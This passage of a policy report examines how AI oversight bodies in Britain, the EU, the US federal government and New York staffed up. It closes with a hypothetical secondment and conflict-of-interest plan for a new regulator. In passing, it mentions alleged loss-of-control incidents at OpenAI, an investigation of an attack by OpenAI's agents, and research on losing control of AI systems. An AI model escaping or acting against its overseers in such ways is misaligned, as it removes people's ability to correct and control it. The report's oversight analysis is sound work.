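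| Advisory board | Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and five others, mostly from national security and medicine |
| Partner organisations | More than 20 by February 2024, including security firms and research non-profits |

The two confirmed secondees came to help design tests of how AI models affect society. The organization that lent them did not train frontier models, so neither had a job at a frontier developer to return to.

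Krueger's case also looks much like a secondment, although neither progress report says whether Cambridge lent him, gave him leave or let him work under a separate contract. He joined to help scope the research programme before the government's AI summit in November 2023. About six months later he went back to academia and advocacy. By then the institute had three research directors, Gal, Irving and Summerfield, who could revise the programme.

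The institute also lost Chowdhury as a research director within a few months of announcing her appointment, although Hogarth said they would find other ways to work together. Leung joined in 2023, became chief technology officer and gave up her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her three years there were longer than a normal two-year secondment, and she remained as vice-chair while taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

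Hogarth's main measure of progress was his team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from 150 in November 2023 to 168 in January 2024. The measure is easy to calculate and hard to inflate with junior recruits, so it suited a body trying to show companies that it understood their models.

But the measure gives little idea of whether an organisation can manage without its borrowed experts. Suppose a team has two permanent researchers with four years' experience each, and it borrows a professor with 12. Its total rises from eight years to 20, then falls back to eight when she leaves. While she is there, the total is the same as if she had taken a permanent job. Hogarth also did not explain how he counted part-time staff such as Gal. A regulator that used this measure would need to report permanent and temporary staff separately.

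### What the British partners contributed

The taskforce got help from organisations that already knew how to test models. One was ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for dangerous capabilities before their release. Another was Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, where Heidy Khlaaf would lead the work with the taskforce. She had led a safety evaluation at OpenAI of Codex, an AI programming model.

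The taskforce had 11 partners by its second progress report, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, and more than 20 by February 2024. The new partners included Apollo, which would help the taskforce understand how people might lose control of AI systems. Some partners may have been paid contractors and others unpaid collaborators, but Hogarth called them all partners.

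These partnerships let a small team start testing quickly, but some of the partners already had ties to the industry. An organisation that evaluates a developer's models before release may want to do so again, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. The taskforce had presented itself as a neutral alternative to companies "marking their own homework", so it needed staff who could check its partners' work as well as the companies'.

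The British institute's limited role reduces that risk. The AI Safety Institute tested 16 models in its first year, but it wrote on its first anniversary that its results were not "government safety certificates". A biased test could mislead ministers, but it would not automatically give a developer permission to release a model. Developers had agreed to testing voluntarily, so the institute depended on their cooperation. The government announced plans in 2024 to give the institute a basis in law, but in autumn 2025 Britain still had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act.

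### The EU AI Office

The European Commission launched the AI Office in 2024 and recruited 27 technology specialists for it in rounds held that March and July. It found senior scientific staff much harder to appoint. Petropoulos and Reddel complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that, more than 100 days into its setup, the office had no head of its AI safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. They worried that the Commission would give the adviser's job to an existing official, who would be unlikely to have the right expertise.

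The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, managed the unit in the meantime, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. During that time, outside experts spent a year drafting the EU Code of Practice. Sioli could accept or reject their work, but she also had the rest of the office to run.

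In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official who had worked on telecoms policy and EU funding for technology. He had a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. That gap matters less if he has strong technical staff, because running an enforcement unit also requires knowing how the Commission makes decisions. But he would have to rely on others to judge a developer's tests.

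The Commission appointed its scientific adviser from outside, which answered the fear that it would only look internally, but the appointment took well over a year. Applications closed in December 2024, and by the time enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Politis does not say whether Abate left his university, took leave or joined part-time.

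Some researchers did join the safety unit early. Its first member was Jan Brauner, from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. Transformer describes all three as staff the office attracted, but gives no details of their contracts.

The office as a whole grew slowly.

| When | Whole office | Safety unit |
|---|---|---|
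| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No separate figure |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | More than 40 |
| Around the start of August 2026 | About 145 | 35 to 37 |

The middle row comes from a written answer to the European Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Virkkunen said most people in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She did not separate permanent officials, contract staff and national experts seconded by their governments, so her answer does not show how many would return to another employer.

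Reports differ slightly on the size of the safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people, while tportal gave 37. The Swedish outlet Dagens PS, in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, cited an estimate of about 35 from the AI researcher Théophile Touzet and a figure of 145 for the whole office from a Commission official. Some people may have left since Virkkunen's answer, or the reporters may have counted only those who work on the most powerful models.

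In autumn 2025 the office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160 if nobody left. When it began enforcing the AI Act the following August, it was still around 15 short, even by the highest total.

### The EU's 38 new posts

At the end of July 2026, just before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The European Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), only estimated about 40 contract posts across 2027. These depended on a budget that the EU had yet to agree, and the Commission could postpone or stop the recruitment.

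The 38 and the 40 may be the same posts, or AP's figure may have referred to the existing safety unit, where other reporters had counted almost as many people. The Commission's notice does not support the idea that 38 additional staff started work in August.

The 40 new posts are for the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, which together had 71 staff. If the Commission filled every post and nobody left, they would have 111. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued in December 2024 that the two units needed at least 200. His figure is a politician's estimate, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* reported that critics were still complaining about the pace and resources of enforcement in October 2026 (Uuk, 2026).

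People who get these jobs will be temporary employees, not secondees, on one-year contracts that the Commission can extend to a total of six years. Extensions would give the office longer to benefit from what they learn than a typical secondment would. But for a specialist with a permanent job elsewhere, a one-year contract is riskier than a secondment.

Applicants must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. They must register in the EU's staffing database and then fill in a separate form expressing interest. If their profile is among the best matches, the Commission may invite them to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both, but passing the test does not guarantee a job offer.

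### The EU's outside advisers

The European Commission has added advisers to its small staff. In June 2026 it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise on how to evaluate models, which models pose systemic risks and how to classify them. The panel first met that summer.

The panel is almost as large as the two enforcement units combined, but its members cannot replace enforcement staff. Panel members can suggest a better test for dangerous capabilities, but an official has to request the model, run or commission the test, and decide what to do about the result. The Commission also created an Advisory Forum with members from universities, civil society and industry.

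The AI Office also gets help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model. Virkkunen did not say whether any ENISA staff had moved to the AI Office, so this help may not involve secondments.

### The US testing centre

The US Commerce Department's centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety within about three months of its founding. Christiano was also one of the British taskforce's first advisers, an early sign that these bodies had few people to choose from.

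The US government later renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier partnerships. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Like the British institute, it depended on agreements with developers for access to such models.

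Evaluators from across government could join CAISI's tests, and a group of specialists from several agencies gave it regular feedback on national security risks. Britain's competition regulators similarly lend one another staff for a single case, although CAISI did not say whether any evaluators formally joined it on loan. A recruit on leave from OpenAI or xAI under the US Tech Force scheme would have a conflict of interest at CAISI, which tests both companies' models.

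Chris Fall became the centre's director in April 2026 and resigned three months later, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. The Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director while continuing to lead the office above the centre.

By October the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By the end of September, NIST, the government standards agency that housed the centre, was also using the new term on its website's topic page, *Super intelligence*.

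On 12 October 2026, CNA relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same report, the commerce secretary had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official said the move was needed because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

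Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department immediately confirmed the plan. It is also unclear whether the three officials would remain employees of the centre, transfer permanently or go on temporary loan. If they continued to run the centre from the White House, the centre would keep their expertise but come under closer political direction. If they took on wider duties, the centre would have to replace three senior people soon after losing its director. The accounts of these changes don't include the centre's headcount, so it is hard to judge how large a loss that would be.

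### New York's DIGIT office

New York had to hire against a fixed deadline. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027. The state's preparations went as follows:

- In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the Act.
- On 13 January 2026, she proposed DIGIT in a speech, as National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) reported.
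- On 27 March, she signed the final version, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).
- On 21 September, she announced DIGIT's first full-time hire.
- On 10 November, the state opened a website where developers could register.

The first hire, Marc Gilman, became deputy director almost six months after Hochul signed the final version of the Act and 102 days before the duties began. He is a technology lawyer who had led compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and taught at Fordham University's law school (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He is a permanent hire from a company, not a secondee. His background suits turning a law into forms and deadlines, but DIGIT would still need someone who could judge whether a developer had tested a model properly.

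In the meantime, DIGIT relied on people already working for the state. It is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). Department staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were working on the Act before Gilman arrived, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state's technology and homeland security departments also helped.

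DIGIT borrowed the financial regulator's staff, but they probably do not count as secondees because DIGIT belongs to the same department. This makes the arrangement simpler, since nobody needs an agreement with another employer or has to worry about a company's shares. But if a bank has a serious cyberattack in January, the department could want its cybersecurity specialists back just as DIGIT receives its first incident reports. A formal secondment might have settled in writing how to handle this.

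Hochul's office said more full-time staff would join DIGIT over the following weeks and months. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, an account of the November launch, names no further hires. The Ukrainian news site Finance.ua reported that the state had budgeted $10.4 million to implement the Act, including computer systems and staff, but had not announced DIGIT's final size. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office expenses, the whole budget would pay for about 41 people for a year, and fewer once the computer systems were paid for.

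DIGIT would have little time to learn on the job. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning facts that reasonably suggest it did. Every three months, developers must also send DIGIT a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Deciding which of these documents need an urgent response takes a good deal of expertise.

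### The research centre and the attorney general's unit

Some of that expertise may come from a new state research centre at Binghamton University. It will bring together 80 researchers to test AI systems independently, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) lists Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University as its interim directors.

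These researchers are experts from outside DIGIT. They could give a small office access to far more specialists than it can afford to employ, and they may already know how developers test their models. DIGIT would need to check their ties to developers, as it would with any academics. The centre was backed by $55 million in donations and capital when Hochul announced it. If any of that money came from a company covered by the Act, the centre's researchers should probably not review that company's framework.

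New York also has a separate legal team for AI. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET). It will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026), which may involve privacy, cybersecurity or scams (PYMNTS, *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight*). ASSET will also help develop policy (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

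DIGIT and ASSET will therefore need some of the same specialists. If a developer reports an incident to DIGIT, and DIGIT concludes that the company ignored a known risk, the attorney general's lawyers may have to prove it in court. A technical expert from DIGIT or Binghamton could be their most useful witness, but the company's lawyers would probably question her independence if she had advised DIGIT on the framework the company is accused of breaking. None of these accounts covers how many technical staff ASSET has or where it will find them.

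### Why Britain hired faster

Transformer suggested that Britain hired faster because it paid better than the normal civil service, had flexible nationality rules and was free from much of the usual procedure. All three reasons are plausible, but the difference in speed depends partly on which staff are counted. Britain had 23 technical researchers after almost eight months, while the EU recruited 27 technology specialists in its two rounds in 2024. Britain did much better at finding scientific leaders, and by August 2025 it had about 90 technical staff, at least twice as many as the EU's whole safety unit had in 2026.

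Pay is the hardest explanation to test. Transformer reports that Britain could exceed normal civil service salaries, but does not give the amounts. The EU offered roughly $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Britain also wrote in its second progress report that "we can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission."

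Higher pay may have helped Britain compete with the EU for staff, even if neither could compete with companies. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the British institute in 2025, but Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from the institute to the AI Office. Transformer does not report why any of them changed jobs, and three moves are too few to separate the effect of salary from that of location, management or the work itself.

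The EU's nationality rule has a clearer effect because it excludes people regardless of salary. A British researcher without EU citizenship cannot take one of the AI Office's contract posts, while the British institute can consider specialists of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. The EU's language requirements narrow the AI Office's choice further. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said there were few European AI specialists and that many of them preferred the United States or cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

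The wish to balance staff among the EU's 27 nationalities is separate from the citizenship rule. András Baneth, who advises on EU staffing, believed it was a political preference, not a formal requirement. If he is right, the Commission could relax it for specialist posts without changing the law.

Slow procedure is the best-supported explanation for the EU's delays. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce AI risks, said candidates had taken other jobs while waiting several months for a decision. He is not neutral, because his organisation wants stronger enforcement and funds Transformer's publisher. But the Commission's own recruitment notice shows how many steps applicants face. The evidence about Britain is thinner. Hogarth said the institute worked like a start-up inside government, but he chaired it, and he did not give the average time from application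 to first day.

Britain had other advantages that could explain much of the gap. It started with £100 million (about $135 million), compared with €46.5 million (about $55 million) for the EU office. Companies had promised it access to their models, and the prime minister had given it a mission with a summit only months away. Its researchers could focus on testing models, whereas the EU office had more than 100 responsibilities under a complicated law. A researcher who wanted to run experiments might have chosen the British job even at the same salary.

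The US and New York bodies make it even less likely that hiring speed has a simple explanation. The US centre quickly hired a leading researcher when it started, but had trouble keeping a director two years later. New York did not have to balance 27 nationalities, yet it took nine months after its law was first signed to hire anyone full-time. Some of that time went on finalising the law and setting up the office, so speed also depends on when a government authorises the posts.

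Pay, nationality rules and procedure probably all helped Britain recruit, but nobody has isolated their effects. The Commission could test part of this claim by recording how long each stage of recruitment takes, how many candidates withdraw and the reasons they give. A faster process would help more than a higher salary if most candidates left while waiting for a decision, but it would make little difference if most declined after seeing the salary.

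## A first-year staffing plan for a new AI oversight body

A new AI oversight body may not be able to recruit as fast as Britain's testing institute did, so before it opens it has to work out how many experts to borrow and when each can leave. The body in this plan is hypothetical, and its staffing numbers are illustrative. It oversees six frontier developers, receives their incident reports, tests their models and can fine them.

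The body needs 12 technical staff from the start of month 1. Two permanent recruits arrive at the start of each month from month 7 to month 12. Each counts as half a worker for the first three months while learning the job.

Five permanent officials are in post from the start and don't count towards the 12: a chief executive, a technical director, a head of operations, a head of investigations and a general counsel. The body should fill the technical director's post first. Petropoulos and Reddel argued that the EU's AI Office would struggle to attract specialists without a well-qualified scientific leader, and a new body with no reputation would probably find it even harder.

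### The staffing gap

| Month | Permanent recruits in post | Full workers they equal | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 12 each month |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 11 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 13 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 15 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The shortfall is 120 person-months (a person-month is one person's work for one month): 72 in months 1 to 6, 45 in months 7 to 12, and 3 in months 13 and 14. The budget for borrowed staff therefore has to run two months into the second year.

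Each post adds to the gap for every month it is empty, plus another 1.5 person-months of work lost to training. A post filled at the start of month 7 therefore adds 7.5 person-months, and one filled at the start of month 12 adds 12.5. If every recruit arrives a month late, the gap grows by 12 person-months, as much as one expert supplies in a year. A three-month delay would raise the total from 120 person-months to 156. If the body could advertise early enough for everyone to arrive three months sooner, the total would fall to 84.

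Advertising permanent jobs is worth trying before the new body assumes that nobody will apply. Hundreds of people applied for two senior AI jobs at Britain's financial regulator, according to EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (2026). But the number of applicants doesn't show how many could do the work, and an established regulator is a safer employer than a new one.

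The simplest way to fill the gap is to second 12 people in month 1 and have them all leave at the same time. If they leave after six months, 48 person-months remain uncovered, and the body drops at once from 12 experienced people to two trainees. If they leave after nine months, 18 person-months remain uncovered, but the body has slightly more staff than it needs in months 7 to 9.

Staggered departures avoid this. To match the shortfall exactly, one secondee would leave at the end of each month from month 6 to month 8, two each month from month 9 to month 11, and one each month from month 12 to month 14. This schedule covers all the work, but new recruits would overlap with the secondees they replace for only about six weeks on average, which is too short for a handover. Tying each departure to the successor's arrival is better.

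| Departure plan | Person-months borrowed | Person-months uncovered | Time with the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leave after six months | 72 | 48 | None |
| All leave after nine months | 108 | 18 | None to three months |
| Departures match the shortfall | 120 | 0 | None to three months |
| Each leaves three months after the successor arrives | 138 | 0 | Three months |
| Each leaves six months after the successor arrives | 174 | 0 | Six months |

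Six-month secondments allow a full handover, but they use 54 more person-months than filling the gap exactly. Three-month secondments use 18 more than filling it exactly. Some of this extra time goes to teaching, which the basic calculation assumes takes no time. If each secondee teaches a successor one day a week for three months, teaching takes about seven person-months in total.

A secondment can also end when a set event happens instead of on a fixed date, as some within the UK Competition Network do. A new body could end a secondment when the expert's successor passes a handover test, and set a latest end date so that the lending organisation can plan.

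The calculation assumes that every secondee can work on everything. Under full recusal, an engineer seconded from a developer would be eligible for only a third of the work, so 12 such engineers would do the work of four.

### Assigning tasks by exposure to conflict

The body divides its 12 technical posts among five tasks. A lender that suits one of them may be a poor choice for another.

| Task | Posts | Suitable lenders | Excluded lenders | Permanent official who decides |
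|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident triage | 3 | Cybersecurity agencies, emergency services, other regulators | All developers, and security firms that work for them | Head of operations |
| Model testing | 4 | Public testing institutes, national laboratories, universities | All developers; also any evaluator with ties to the developer whose model is under test | Technical director |
| Writing thresholds | 2 | Universities, other regulators at home or abroad | Developers, their investors, and firms that sell audits or compliance advice | Chief executive |
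| Company investigations | 2 | Competition, data protection and financial regulators | The company, its rivals, its auditors and its law firms | Head of investigations |
| Enforcement | 1 | Other regulators, public prosecutors | Developers, and law firms or consultancies with developers as clients | Chief executive, advised by the general counsel |

Incident triage means sorting reports by urgency. A secondee could help her employer just by marking its report as routine, and few people would look at it again. The head of operations should therefore reread a random sample of the reports that staff mark as routine.

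Three people working 40 hours a week also cannot keep a desk open day and night. A week has 168 hours, so that would take more than four people, even before holidays. California's government has recommended that developers report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If a body with a similar deadline wants to respond at weekends, its testers and investigators will have to take turns on call.

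The body could receive many reports. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, claims 80 incidents at the company showed a loss of control. A regulator might not count every alleged incident as reportable, but 80 reports a year would occupy the whole triage team if each took two people one week to assess.

Many people with the right experience for model testing work for evaluators that already have agreements with developers. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators can see internal material such as source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

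A developer can influence an evaluator without paying it a fee. METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR staffer Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, though this doesn't show that METR softened any finding.

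If the body excluded these evaluators from all testing, it would lose some of the most experienced people available. It makes more sense to bar each one only from testing the models of developers it has agreements with. An Apollo researcher could then test another company's model but not OpenAI's. The rule would stop working if all six developers signed agreements with the same few evaluators, and the body would then need to rely on public institutes and universities.

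Thresholds need the strictest exclusions because they apply to every developer at once. Firms that sell audits also have an interest in them, since a lower threshold may bring those firms more clients. The drafters still need information from developers, and they can get it without borrowing developers' staff by using working groups like those in SB 813, a new California law. The law requires the state to hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and to report the findings to the legislature, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). There, one company's engineer can challenge another's claim about what a test costs, while the body's own drafters write the rule.

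In a company investigation, a secondee from a rival is almost as unsuitable as one from the company itself. She may gain if the company loses, and she would see its confidential files before going back to compete with it. Former employees of the company also need checking. AB 1405, another new California law, bars an audit firm from assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A regulator could copy the rule, but 12 months seems short, since an engineer who left 13 months ago may have built the safety system that failed.

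The enforcement specialist explains the technical evidence and has no say in the penalty. A company may appeal a fine long after a secondee has left, so this should be one of the first posts the body fills permanently.

### Consultants, panels and public testing institutes

Consultants suit work with a clear end, such as designing the system for case files, but they may be scarce. In Legal 500's *Finding AI Governance Talent* (2026), a recruiter describes searching for consultants to join a technology company on secondment and assess its uses of AI. The recruiter found only a handful of people already doing that work, and the few with deeper experience were expensive. Most of the people it approached had permanent jobs, and a fixed term was a lot to ask of them. The recruiter's later searches went much faster.

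The recruiter sells this service, and its client wanted lawyers for a company's internal checks, not model testers for a regulator. The recruiter's most useful advice is that building a framework and applying it take different people. The body needs people who can build procedures from nothing in its first six months, but by month 10 it mostly needs people who can apply them consistently. Extending the original team's secondments may therefore be the wrong way to cover for a recruit who starts late.

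An expert panel can find mistakes in a draft but supplies very little labour. If ten members each work two days a month, the panel provides 20 days of work, roughly as much as one full-time employee.

A contract with a public testing institute provides a whole team, with equipment and methods that the oversight body would otherwise have to build. The institute also keeps its knowledge when one of its researchers leaves. The drawback is that the institute has its own relationship with the developers. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that Britain's institute is treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. Developers might share fewer models with it if they thought its findings could lead to a fine.

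The body could reduce that problem by obtaining models under its own legal powers and passing them to the institute under a separate contract. The contract should entitle the body to the full test files and specify whose work takes priority in an emergency. Without the priority clause, a minister could redirect the testers just when the body needed them.

### A shared pool for several regulators

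If four regulators each need a testing specialist for a quarter of the week, they could share one person instead of hiring four. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) proposed a broader version of this idea for Britain. The government's Office for AI commissioned the study, and the researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes.

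The interviewees described gaps in knowledge and skills, weak coordination and difficulty attracting and keeping specialists. Existing forums covered only some regulators and lacked secure funding. The report recommended an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, which would train regulators' staff, look for gaps in regulation, build shared tools and help regulators share people and equipment. Regulators would join voluntarily but have strong incentives to do so. The hub would be based at a politically independent institution with recognised expertise in AI, a description that fitted the Turing Institute itself.

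The interviews are good evidence that regulators wanted help, but not that a hub would have worked or that a regulator would have lent its best specialist to another when both were busy.

The OECD's policy database lists *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* as "Inactive – initiative complete", but that entry describes the study and doesn't show whether anyone built the hub. According to the Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence*, Britain's approach in late 2023 still relied on each regulator to maintain its own expertise, although ministers had proposed some central functions.

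British regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose members include the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. In November 2026 the forum sent ministers a joint letter on personal AI agents. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that after Meta launched an agent called Muse, the competition regulator got the company to change its consumer terms, and the data protection regulator agreed a voluntary monitoring arrangement with it. The financial regulator issued its own statement on the same day that the competition regulator announced the changes.

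The Muse case shows a difficulty with sharing one specialist. Regulators tend to need AI expertise at the same time, because a single product can raise questions for several of them in the same week. A pool works well for training, shared tools and research that can wait. For urgent work, it needs a rule about who goes first. A new body with little influence might end up last, so it shouldn't rely on a pool for incident triage.

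### Approved private auditors

A regulator can also approve private auditors and let the companies pay for much of the testing. California has gone furthest in writing this into law. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have let private organisations certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. A later version created a state commission. Amendments in August 2026 removed the commission and made clear that audits would be voluntary. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed these changes but still considered a state framework for auditors premature.

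Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September. It lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. When it sets its criteria, the agency must consider whether an auditor's staff have enough technical knowledge and whether the auditor is free of control by the company it assesses. The auditor may accept a market-rate fee from that company, but the fee can't depend on the result.

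An agency that approves outside auditors needs fewer testers of its own, but it still needs experts on staff who can recognize a poor test.

Timing also limits this option, because a body that opened in early 2027 would have no approved auditors to call on in its first months. Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria by 1 May 2027, and the ban on unregistered auditors doesn't start until 2029.

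An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result is still under some pressure to keep its client. California's November 2026 recommendations suggest that officials consider assigning auditors to companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Either change would do more for independence than another disclosure form, because the company would no longer choose who checks it.

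The recommendations would also require independent testing throughout a model's development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed auditors would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would give regulators much better information, but it would also let private firms help write the thresholds. In early December the proposals were still awaiting the legislature's return on 7 December, Wiblin noted in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

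The federal approach leaves more to the companies. Six of them promised the White House they would hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes a White House statement. MeriTalk reported that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's AI task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify and enforce. A regulator would need a right to see those reports, because otherwise it might learn of a failed test only if the company chose to mention it.

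The head of the White House AI task force may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). That organisation could second engineers to a regulator to explain technical standards, but it would have the same conflict of interest as the developers.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. Both points are reasons to keep investigations and enforcement inside the public body, however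 many auditors it approves.

### Where a mix works better than secondment alone

Each source of expertise suits different parts of the job.

| Source | Best use in the first year | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Daily work under the body's own managers | Knowledge leaves with the person |
| Consultants | Systems and procedures with a clear end | Cost, and clients in the industry |
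| Expert panel | Second opinions on thresholds | Very little labour |
| Shared pool | Training and common tools | Several regulators may need it at once |
| Public testing institute | Model testing | Other duties, and its own ties to developers |
| Approved private auditors | Routine tests, once the approval system exists | Dependence on the companies they assess |

The hypothetical body could fill the four testing posts by contract and the other eight by secondment. One permanent tester should arrive in month 7 so that someone besides the technical director can judge the contractor's work. The other three permanent testers can come last, one in month 11 and two in month 12. The two threshold writers should arrive in months 7 and 8, the enforcement specialist in month 8, the investigators in month 9, and the triage staff in months 10 and 11.

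With this order, the contract covers the testing posts, which account for 44 of the 120 person-months in the gap. The other eight posts account for 76. If each of the eight secondees stays for three months after their successor arrives, the body borrows 88 person-months. Adding the contract brings the total to 132, six fewer than the 138 it would need with 12 secondees on the same terms. The body could use those six to keep both threshold writers for another three months, because their successors will have to defend the rules for years.

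The saving is small, and it exists only because the contract includes no handover period for the testers. The mix is more useful because the body has to find eight suitable secondees instead of 12, and its testing doesn't stop when one person returns to their employer. The body can also compare results. If the institute does the work of three testers and a university laboratory does the work of one, the laboratory can repeat a sample of the institute's tests, which is difficult to arrange when all the testers work together.

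The body should start with only secondees, the testing contract and a small panel. If each source takes the technical director two days a month to manage, these three would take six of her 20 working days, while all six available sources would take 12. A shared pool and approved auditors can wait until the second year, when she has permanent staff to manage them.

### The timetable and what should stop it

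| Stage | What should be in place | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening | Five permanent officials, eight signed loans, the testing contracts and adverts for the first permanent jobs | Staff deal with an invented incident report that arrives on a Sunday night |
| End of month 3 | First draft of the thresholds | Panel members propose one stricter and one looser version, and the technical director defends the draft without the secondees |
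| End of month 5 | Signed acceptances from the four recruits due in months 7 and 8 | The head of operations matches each name to a post and a secondee |
| End of month 9 | Six permanent recruits | The permanent tester repeats one of the institute's tests and explains any difference; the enforcement specialist presents a mock case alone |
| End of month 11 | Ten permanent recruits | The new threshold writers apply the rules to a case that the notes don't cover |
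| End of month 14 | Twelve permanent recruits and no secondees | Staff handle invented incidents at two developers in the same week |

The month 5 check is the most important because the body can still act on it. If only two of the four recruits have accepted, the chief executive has a month to extend a secondment or raise the salary on offer. By month 9 the first secondees are about to leave, and a replacement recruited then would arrive after they had gone.

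Some problems should stop the plan until the body has fixed them:

- A secondee is three months from leaving and nobody has accepted the permanent job. She should take on no new projects and spend the remaining time on records and urgent cases.
- One lender or contractor provides more than three of the 12 workers. The body should accept nobody else from it, since a recall could remove over a quarter of its technical staff.
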